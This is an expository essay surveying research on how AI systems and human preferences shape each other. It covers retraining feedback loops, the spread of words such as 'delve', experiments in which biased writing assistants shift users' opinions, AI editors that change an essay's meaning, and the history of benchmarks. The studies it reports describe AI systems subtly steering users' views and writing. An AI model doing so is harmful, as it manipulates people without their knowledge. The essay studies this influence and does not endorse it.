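The mathematics does not determine which of Bob's preferences should take priority. If the recommender had instead offered difficult novels, which Bob disliked at first and then came to love, every number in the model could be the same, yet many people would think the system had done him a favour. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore argues that developers should measure and govern how AI systems shape preferences over time, as well as asking whether the systems satisfy them. Deciding which changes are legitimate remains a philosophical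 problem.

### When preferences follow the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which a generative model and its users' preferences change each other. In each round, the model produces several items and users pick one, usually an item close to their current preferences. The developer trains the next model on the chosen items, sometimes mixed with reference data from outside the loop. The users' preferences then move a small step from where they were towards the new model's average output.

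If the developer uses no reference data, the model can end up producing only one item, which users come to like best. Any item can become the only one produced if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the users' preferences. This can happen because users' preferences come to match whatever the model produces. If their preferences were fixed, an item they liked less than its rivals could not persist in this way.

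Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and ten kinds of picture. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so 20 rounds could replace at most about 18% of the original preference. The results would probably have been much the same if the users' preferences had never changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated selection narrows what a model produces, but much weaker evidence about any added effect of changing preferences.

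With enough reference data, the model and the users reach the same end point wherever they start. In the experiment, when reference images made up 90% of the training data, all ten kinds stayed close to equal shares. The proof does not cover this result, because with the strong preferences used in the experiment, it applies only when less than about one part in ten billion of the data comes from the loop. Even if users choose almost at random, it requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of the total. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds describe the worst case, and the loop may well settle under much looser conditions.

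Hardt reaches a similar conclusion about language models with a simpler argument. If a tenth of the text in every round is new human writing and the rest comes from the previous model, the model's distance from human writing shrinks by a tenth each round. Even a small fixed share of human text therefore eventually brings the model close to human writing.

Both results assume that the outside data does not change. Human writing can pull a model back only if it has not itself moved towards the model's style. If the people who write the "fresh" text have picked up habits from chatbots, the reference data carries some of the model's influence. The choice of reference data also determines where the loop ends. Wei and colleagues show how a developer could choose it to keep rare kinds of picture above a minimum share with little downside, but the developer must decide which kinds to protect.

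### How sensitive are real people?

None of these models shows that people respond to AI at all, let alone as strongly as the examples assume. The number 0.5 in the headings example is invented. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they chose how loan applicants would react and how strongly. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already has an accurate model of how people's preferences change.

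Researchers have measured influence in a few real markets. *Performative Power* (2022), which proposes a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour, draws on an earlier study of search advertising. In that study, moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21%. However, a better position can bring more clicks without making anyone like the product more.

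In principle, a company could estimate its influence on taste from its own retraining record. Hardt proves that three successive versions are enough in models like the headings example. The chatbot went from no headings to two and then to three, so the second change was half the size of the first. This ratio is the response of 0.5, and the company can use it to calculate the original taste for two headings.

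The method fails if something else changes taste in the meantime. Suppose a fashion in magazines raises the original taste from two headings to three just before the second retraining. The chatbot then goes from no headings to two to four, and the company calculates a response of 1, which is twice the true figure and the point at which the loop stops settling.

Random assignment would deal with this problem, as it would for the panel that marked the ankle answer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research in which suitable randomness in a model's predictions lets analysts separate the model's influence from other influences. Suppose a company gave randomly chosen readers answers with four headings for several months and gave other readers answers with none. If the response were 0.5, the first group would end up wanting two more headings than the second.

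## Whether people are adopting the style of chatbots

Hiromu Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, told Scientific American that he noticed himself using "delve" more about a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. ChatGPT used that word far more often than people did, so the word's spread could help show whether chatbots were changing how people express themselves. Researchers have since counted "delve" and several hundred similar words in millions of papers, news sentences and conversations.

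These counts come closest to measuring how strongly people respond to chatbots, but they record what people say and write, not what they think is good. People could use "delve" ten times as often without changing their standards for good prose.

### Words in scientific papers and news

The biggest changes are in scientific writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They adapted a method used to count excess deaths during the pandemic. They extended each word's recent trend to estimate how often scientists would have used it without chatbots, then compared that estimate with actual use. Their preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), reported that "delves" appeared in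 28 times as many abstracts as the trend predicted.

Earlier sudden jumps in word use involved words like "ebola" and "lockdown", which spread because scientists had something new to write about. The words that jumped in 2024 were nearly all stylistic, such as "crucial" and "notably". Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, show how to get from a word count to an estimate of AI use. Let q be the share of papers that contain a certain word, h the share that would contain it if people wrote without AI, and m the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. If u is the share of papers that had help from AI, then

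q = (1 − u)h + um

and so u = (q − h)/(m − h). Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, so u must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, half of all abstracts contained the word "these", while the old trend predicted 33%. That gives 0.17/0.67, so at least 25% of abstracts had help from AI. Grouping many such words together tightens the estimate, because almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them. By this method, 89% of the full papers published that month showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

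All of this depends on h, which is a forecast. If scientists who don't use chatbots have picked up chatbot vocabulary from their colleagues' papers, the method counts them as users. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people who avoid those words would lower the estimate. They believe both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by AI. Surveys support their view. In one from mid-2025, more than 70% of responding researchers said they used AI to help them write.

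Their estimate for 2025 was 37% for papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for papers from other countries. This difference is also consistent with scientists using chatbots to correct their English, though it could arise because people still learning a language pick up new words more readily.

The pattern extends beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave an OpenAI model the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of roughly 100,000 AI endings and in 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

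Juzek then took the 20 most overused words in each language and checked whether they had become more common in real news by 2023 and 2024. They had become more common in 26 languages and rarer in eight. Their use rose by 15.1% on average, and by much more in Romanian (89%) and German (71%), while the use of a set of comparison words fell by 4.5%. But journalists, like scientists, can paste text from a chatbot, so neither news nor scientific writing shows whether anyone's own vocabulary has changed.

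### Unscripted speech

Speech is better evidence than writing because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words like "significant" were becoming more common in both the abstracts and the talks at machine-learning conferences. Prepared talks are weaker evidence than conversation, though, because some of the speakers may have been reading from AI-written notes.

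By far the largest study is *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024). It covered 740,249 hours of talk from 360,445 academic YouTube videos and 771,591 podcast episodes. To find the words that ChatGPT overuses, the researchers asked several versions of the model to polish scientific abstracts written by people, then compared the edited abstracts with the originals. Each word's score is the natural logarithm of its odds of appearing after editing divided by its odds before. If "delve" appeared in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts before editing and 52 afterwards, its odds would have risen about 55-fold, giving a score of 4. Its actual score was above 4, the highest of any word.

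They then estimated how common "delve" would have become without ChatGPT, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the average matched the frequency of "delve" as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release, then checked whether the two diverged afterward.

Suppose "delve" appears in 14 of every 1,000 talks before the release, one comparison word in 10 and another in 20. A mixture of 60% of the first and 40% of the second also gives 14. If the two words later rise to 11 and 21, the mixture predicts 15 for "delve". If "delve" actually reaches 22, the estimated effect of ChatGPT is the extra 7. (A real control has to match years of monthly figures, not just one.)

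Yakura and colleagues put 100 comparison words through the same procedure to see how often such a gap appears by chance. In academic talks, none diverged from its control as sharply as "delve". The use of many of the 20 most overused words grew by 25% to 50% a year after the release, though the use of others hardly changed. In podcasts, "delve" rose significantly relative to its control in science and technology, business and education, but not in religion or sport.

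The first version of the study had two weaknesses. It did not separate uses of the adjective "swift" from mentions of Taylor Swift. It also built its controls from words close in meaning to the one under study. If people began to say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer, and a control that included it would exaggerate the effect.

A 2026 revision addresses both problems. It excludes the 20 words closest in meaning and uses a language model to check which sense each speaker intended. It also keeps only podcasts that sound unscripted, as judged by a classifier trained on the judgments of people who listened for hesitations and repetitions. Among the 36 most overused words in science and technology podcasts, the use of 28 grew faster after the release than before it, 13 of them clearly. On average their growth sped up by about 7% a year, while chance could easily have produced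 3%. The use of "delve" rose to about one and a half times its earlier rate, and removing the ten shows that used it most made no difference.

The effect is real but modest, and the method cannot identify its cause. When Yakura and colleagues looked for any words whose usage trend changed after ChatGPT's release, "pandemic" and "vaccine" had fallen and "python" and "gpu" had risen, for reasons unrelated to how ChatGPT writes. The case for ChatGPT's influence is that use of the words it overuses most accelerated as a group, and only around its release.

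In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied a much smaller sample, 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the podcasts. Overall, these 20 became about 23% more common, while their synonyms barely changed. But only 14 of them rose, five significantly: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". "Crucial" and "realm" fell significantly.

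"Delve" rose by 47%, very close to the increase that Yakura and colleagues found, but this was based on roughly 30 uses before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance. The increase in "align" may be because people on technology podcasts now talk a lot about aligning AI with human values. Although each podcast supplied as many episodes after 2022 as before, Lex Fridman's episodes grew so much longer that they went from about a fifth of all the words to nearly a third, so he and his guests could account for some of the change.

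Anderson and colleagues warn that nobody can observe the same speakers in a world without chatbots. Researchers can try to estimate how those speakers would have talked by using a synthetic control, but they build it from other words spoken by the same people, who all live in a world with ChatGPT. Stronger evidence would come from following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI text each reads.

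### How "delve" got into chatbots

Chatbots learn from human writing, yet they use some words much more often than people do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that an earlier paper by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward found no explanation in the models' design or in the text they learned from. That left training on human choices as the main suspected cause.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this with two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before that training and one from after. Each version wrote endings for nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the first version to 51.4 in the second, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The second version had also been through other kinds of training, so this comparison alone can't show which kind caused the increases.

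Juzek and Ward therefore recruited 400 people for an experiment, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire their raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts with the same content and about the same length, one of which had many more of the suspect words. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mainly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

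Training on a reward model can make a style that raters only slightly prefer nearly universal in a chatbot's answers. A 52.4% preference for one style over another corresponds to a gap in reward of about 0.096. If a chatbot starts out writing both styles equally often, it will write the preferred one 72% of the time when the strength of training, β, is 10, and 92% of the time when β is 25.

However, Juzek and Ward removed from the experiment every abstract that contained "delve" or any of the other 20 most notorious words, because they expected people to recognise and react against them. They showed that raters like the kind of word chatbots overuse, but not that raters ever liked "delve". Raters may have reacted against "nuanced", since the wordier abstract won only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, against 54.5% for the rest.

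It is unclear why raters would like such words. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more popular before chatbots, so the models may have learned a younger generation's taste. Some have suggested that "delve" is more common in African English, but Juzek and Ward report that later work has not confirmed this. Raters may instead skim unfamiliar text and use impressive vocabulary as a proxy for quality, which is the same mistake made by the essay graders that gave high marks to sophisticated gibberish.

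### Words that people stopped using

In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words typical of AI writing. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked some of these words in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv and found that the use of "delve", "intricate" and "realm" began to fall almost at once. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which is too common to arouse suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using chatbots but edited out the words that had become suspect.

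Other researchers attributed the fall in "delve" to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall would have started later if GPT-4o had caused it. Their argument is reasonable, but Yakura and colleagues' measurements weaken it. Editing abstracts with GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold, compared with 100-fold for a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated 9 April 2024 and 40-fold for GPT-4o. As people moved to newer models, "delve" would have become rarer even if nobody had edited the models' output. The sudden turn in April still suggests that some authors were avoiding the word.

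By 2026 the models had changed so much that it was hard to tell whether people were avoiding words associated with chatbots. GPT-5 uses "delve" slightly less than people do. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 typical AI words in papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Eleven had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those had fallen below their original level by 2026. The paper attributes the decline to newer models rather than to authors avoiding the words out of embarrassment, because only some of the words declined. But the same pattern would appear if authors avoided only the words they had read about.

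Less noticeable habits have lasted. In the conference papers, other measures of style did not reverse when the use of "delve" fell. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, found that typical AI words declined during 2025. Emphatic words kept rising and qualifying words kept falling, and nobody had published a warning about either change.

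The use of "delve" in podcasts also fell after 2024. Speakers may have become self-conscious about the word, or heard and read it less often once newer models stopped using it. If the decline was partly due to avoidance, the published lists of AI words were counterperformative, because publishing them made the words on them less reliable signs of AI.

### Pasting, imitation, fashion or taste

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fits the counts |
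|---|---|---|
| People paste or lightly edit AI text | A large jump in writing and little change in unscripted speech | Very well for writing |
| People imitate words they have met in AI text | A rise in unscripted speech as well | Fairly well, since speech changed modestly |
| The words were already coming into fashion | Growth at the old pace | Badly for "delve" in writing, less badly for speech |
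| People have come to think the words make better prose | Higher ratings for the same text | The counts cannot test it |

Fashion is the easiest of these explanations to check in writing, because there are records of how quickly word use was changing before chatbots. In engineering abstracts, words typical of AI writing became about 16% more common between 2015 and 2022. At roughly that rate, "delve" would have stayed below one use per million words, but it rose from 0.7 to 8.1. An existing fashion may have influenced which words the raters liked, but it can't explain so large an increase without chatbots.

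The changes are much smaller in speech than in writing, so fashion is a more plausible alternative explanation. A synthetic control can account for a word whose use was already rising steadily, but not for one that happened to take off in late 2022 for some other reason.

There is independent evidence that people imitate chatbots, at least briefly. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and measured how much each side adopted the other's wording beyond chance. For nouns, users scored 0.141, slightly above the 0.104 to 0.132 that people score with each other, while ChatGPT scored 0.442. So people adapt to a chatbot about as much as to another person. The scores don't measure whether people keep using the words afterwards. A podcast guest who prepared with ChatGPT that morning may say "delve" on air and not again for a month. Experiments can test imitation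 much more directly.

Even if people kept imitating chatbots, that would not mean their standards for good writing had changed. People pick up "touch base" from colleagues and still find it ugly. As with law schools, detecting a change in standards would require blind judgements repeated over many years. Juzek and Ward's raters provided one set of judgements after ChatGPT's release, but there is no earlier set to compare it with.

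The best sign of a changed standard in this work is that authors avoid words associated with chatbots, which is the opposite of adopting their style. If authors delete "delve" because they expect readers to think less of them for using it, they believe readers now object to a word that would have passed without comment in 2021. Chatbots would then have changed what counts as good prose by making a word they often use look bad.

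## Experiments on how AI changes people's writing and judgement

In experiments, researchers can randomly assign who uses AI and choose what to measure. This brings them closer to knowing whether a scientist who writes "delve" pasted the word, picked it up or came to like it, which word counts cannot show. For example, a student who writes with a chatbot may hand in an essay full of headings. If she loses access, she may keep using headings out of habit. She may also start to think less of essays without them.

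Most experiments measure what people write while AI is helping them, which is poor evidence of their standards because much of the text is the AI's. What people write later without AI is better evidence, though they can keep up a habit without liking it. The most direct evidence is how people judge work.

### Writing with AI switched on

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, an OpenAI model to use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it generate much of the essay.

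Compared with essays written without AI, the heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Another AI model classified the essays, and the share it labelled as taking no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users.

That last figure is not a clean experimental result, because participants were randomly given access to the model but chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. A fair comparison would be between all 55 participants with access and the 45 without. If the light users stayed neutral as often as people without AI, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%. It would be smaller still if most undecided people had become heavy users.

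Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, so they could evidently still tell their own voice from the model's. But they were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested AI as an editor. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the revisions.

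One measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when two texts use each word equally often and rises as their word frequencies diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 against their first drafts. Revisions by Anthropic's model averaged 0.476, and many by OpenAI's model scored above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to fix only the grammar removed the "perhaps" and added a hope of enjoying the cars' advantages later.

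The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays in many directions, while all three models changed it in much the same direction. This is good evidence of how the models alter a text, but the students had no chance to reject the models' changes, so the comparison doesn't show which ones they would have accepted.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could reject.

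The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. However, the significance test overstates how certain the result is, because it treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent even though each writer appears in dozens of them.

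AI suggestions brought Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided essays, but brought Americans' essays only 0.12 closer to Indians' unaided ones. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, in which writers didn't reveal favourite foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

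The AI supplied about half the text of the Indian participants' essays. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi. Essays about Diwali written with its help tended to mention sweets and family gatherings but not the worship of the goddess Laxmi. Someone who accepts a bland sentence about Diwali to finish a task that pays $2 may still think a fuller description is better.

### After the AI is gone

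To find out whether the effects of using AI last, researchers have to test people after taking the AI away. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 college students did creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, every day for a week. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days. On the days in between, 31 randomly chosen students used it.

The ChatGPT group's ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness while the students had access, but most of that advantage was gone by the seventh day. Their ideas stayed more alike for longer. A month later, when everyone listed uses for a sponge without help, the average similarity between ideas was 0.39 in the former ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other, although the two groups had started out almost equal. The students may have remembered the kinds of answer ChatGPT gives. The result needs repeating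 because the study had so few people and similarity was again calculated over pairs.

Liu and colleagues also asked students to pick their own most creative idea, then measured how far below the student's top-rated idea independent judges had scored it. On the seventh day, the average shortfall in novelty was 1.03 points for the ChatGPT group and 0.97 for the others. If five days of ChatGPT had changed students' idea of creativity, their choices should have moved away from the judges' scores. They did not, although a study this small could easily miss a modest change.

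### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

Larger experiments have measured people's opinions, such as their views on social media, after they write with AI. People make these judgements once the AI has stopped helping, although an opinion about social media is not a standard of good writing.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against social media. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect on the posts was about 0.5 standard deviations.

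In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted people's stated opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These shifts were less than half the size of the changes in what people wrote.

Naaman worked on both this study and the one with Indian and American writers. In March 2026, Naaman, Sterling Williams-Ceci and others published a follow-up to this study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants and covered topics such as the death penalty and standardised testing. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point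 scale.

The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions. This group was self-selected, but its members probably disagreed with the AI more than most to begin with, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

Warnings before or after the task made no difference. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But warnings have worked in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that they reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots persuade people less when they seem politically biased. Perhaps people argue back more easily in a conversation than when half a sentence appears as they type.

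Both writing-assistant experiments surveyed people after a single writing task, so neither shows whether the new opinions lasted even until the next day.

### Judging after exposure

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closest to an experiment on changed standards. Participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

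New participants then judged each group of faces before seeing the program's answer, so they could not have been copying it. They said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the program and 61.4% of the time by the last round. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such increase.

The program exaggerated the bias because its training data were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random answers with a three-point lean towards "more sad", it gave that answer for every group, since the more common answer was always the best guess. Training it on accurate answers with the same lean kept its bias at three points. A reward model predicts probabilities, so it need not exaggerate a bias in this way, but strongly training another model on its scores can have a similar result.

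In another of their experiments, people looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards they were more likely to pick a White man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager, while people who had looked at abstract patterns were not. This experiment is closer to everyday reading of chatbot answers, since the pictures gave no advice.

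All these participants were trying to get a fact right, and the AI misled them. Whether an answer should have headings is not a question of fact. No trial appears to have given randomly chosen people chatbot answers for months and then tested which answers they prefer.

Several blind comparisons show what people like now. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers favoured AI passages over those of trained writers for quality, with odds 1.82 times as high. Readers with a master's degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), such experts showed an 82.7% preference for human writing, but a 62% preference for AI writing once the models had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works. Because the AI writing had changed, the judges may have applied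 the same standard throughout. Interviews suggest that the result unsettled them, since some expert writers began to question what good writing is, but nobody tested whether they later judged differently.

The best evidence of a change over time is observational, and it suggests that reviewers' preferences have moved away from AI style. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied 124,615 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2018, an abstract that was one standard deviation above average in its use of long general words, excluding technical terms, was associated with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025, the association was −0.015.

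The papers had changed too, so Zheng needed a fixed standard and used reviews that a single family of AI models had written in early 2025, with one prompt, for papers from every year. In these reviews, the reward for long words was 0.080 for the 2018 papers and 0.082 for the 2025 papers, which suggests the change came from the reviewers. Some reviewers may have secretly used AI, but if that AI also favored long words, its use would have made the fall look smaller than it was.

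This could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Submissions grew from under 1,000 to more than 11,000, so many of the later reviewers were new. Reviewers may also have valued long words only because elaborate prose took effort and so could be a sign of a careful author. If so, once a chatbot could produce such prose in seconds, they stopped using it as a proxy for good research without changing their standard of what good research is.

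AI-written reviews can also change a conference's criteria, even if no reviewer changes their mind. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-written reviews of the same roughly 9,000 papers submitted to the 2026 conference. The AI reviews commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility, and gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews.

### How much people change their minds anyway

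To show that AI has changed people's judgement, researchers have to account for how often people change it without AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past drinking. Six cases came up twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

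On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, more often in cases with difficult trade-offs. If these departures were random, two answers by the same person to the same case would differ between 11% and 32% of the time. (For the higher figure, one answer has to be usual and the other unusual, in either order, which gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.)

Some of the change followed a pattern. The researchers fitted a decision rule to each person's answers in each session, and a person's rules from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people gradually gave more weight to the one feature they cared about most. If all the participants had been using a chatbot that fortnight, researchers without a control group could easily have attributed these changes to it.

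People seem no more consistent when they judge AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same chatbot reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply was a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model.

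Judgements of style also vary. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a common writing pattern, choosing from several labels that included "annoying". The examples included 80 hidden repeats. One person gave 61 of the repeats the same label both times, and the other did so for 67. Only nine of their 32 changes were to or from "annoying". The second person's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers also rose from 5.6% to 10% between two batches labelled on different days.

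### A trial that would settle it

A good trial could build on the comparison suggested earlier by randomly assigning people to receive chatbot answers with either four headings or none for six months. Both groups would get the same information. Giving only one group a chatbot would be less useful, because using one may also change what people know and how hard they work. Participants would still read other AI text, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect.

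Participants would compare pairs of answers at the start, at the end, and again three months after they stopped using the chatbot. In some pairs, the two answers would have the same content, but only one would have headings. In others, the answer with headings would be less accurate, to measure how much accuracy people would give up for a style they liked. Researchers would have to hide who wrote each answer, because Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that people favoured literary passages they thought a human had written. The 556 people in that study read passages by Raymond Queneau and GPT-4, some with false labels.

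Because people judge inconsistently, an effect would be harder to see. If they give the opposite of their settled preference 20% of the time, a real shift of ten percentage points looks like six. But the trial would not have to be huge. Suppose each person judges 40 pairs each time, and tastes also drift over six months for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of ten points. With about 140 people in each group, the trial would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point difference.

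Keeping participants would be harder. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 finished all five sessions. People who hate headings might drop out of the headings group, so the researchers would need to follow up with everyone they had assigned to a group, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

| Result in the headings group, compared with the other | Likely explanation |
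|---|---|
| They write with more headings but don't prefer them | Habit |
| They prefer headings at six months but not at nine | Familiarity that wears off |
| They still prefer headings at nine months, until they learn that the content is identical | They took headings as a sign of better advice |
| They still prefer headings at nine months, even knowing this | A changed standard |
| They like headings less | Boredom or distrust |

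If participants could also choose how many headings an answer should have, the trial would measure the response that researchers have to assume when they model retraining. For example, if the headings group wanted one more heading on average than the other group, the response would be 0.25, and retraining in the earlier example would settle at about 2.7 headings instead of four.

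## Whether benchmarks define what counts as AI capability

Since the late 1980s, the researchers who build chatbots have relied mostly on benchmarks to decide which of two systems is better and whether their field is making progress. A high benchmark score can be wrong only if it is an estimate of how capable a system is, rather than what researchers mean by capability.

### How shared test sets came to organise the field

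Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on programs to read handwriting, but each tested its program on its own examples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Orr and Kang (2024) report in *AI as a Sport* that when the two tested other people's methods on these cards, one method was only 19.6% accurate, although its inventors had reported 78.4%.

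Highleyman posted copies of the cards to anyone who asked. He called them an incomplete, temporary standard and thought a formal one would need much more care, but researchers adopted them anyway. Convenience still strongly influences which benchmarks researchers choose. Orr and Kang cite Bernard Koch and others, who found that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other fields.

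Until the 1980s, American military funding for AI came with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) draws on a history of one large programme whose managers lacked the expertise to assess the work they were funding and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked at meetings. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the military research agency DARPA, proposed a competition instead. Researchers would run their speech-recognition programs on recordings the programs had never processed, and whoever transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant.

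The first contest, in 1987, compared a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University with a statistical model from BBN. The statistical model unexpectedly won by a narrow margin, and the next year it won easily, although linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Counting correct words is a crude measure, because a mistake in a name is weighted the same as a mistake in "the", but it settled the argument over which approach worked better, which years of debate had not.

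Benchmarks then spread to other parts of AI and changed what researchers could publish. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine-learning conferences. Early papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which encouraged researchers to invent methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs, and in them a method that is one point more accurate looks better even if it needed a thousand times as much data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's conclusion that, for scientists who need record scores, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones."

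ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, is the most famous example of a benchmark changing the field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved a much lower error rate on it than earlier systems had. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats this result as the start of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Many researchers had looked down on deep learning until then. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says he thinks they began to change their minds only after seeing striking results on a test that everyone understood. He also thinks that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years or never happened.

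*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Large neural networks were unusually good at raising accuracy, so researchers who judged by accuracy favoured them. The networks were also very hard to interpret, which left researchers with little except accuracy to judge them by.

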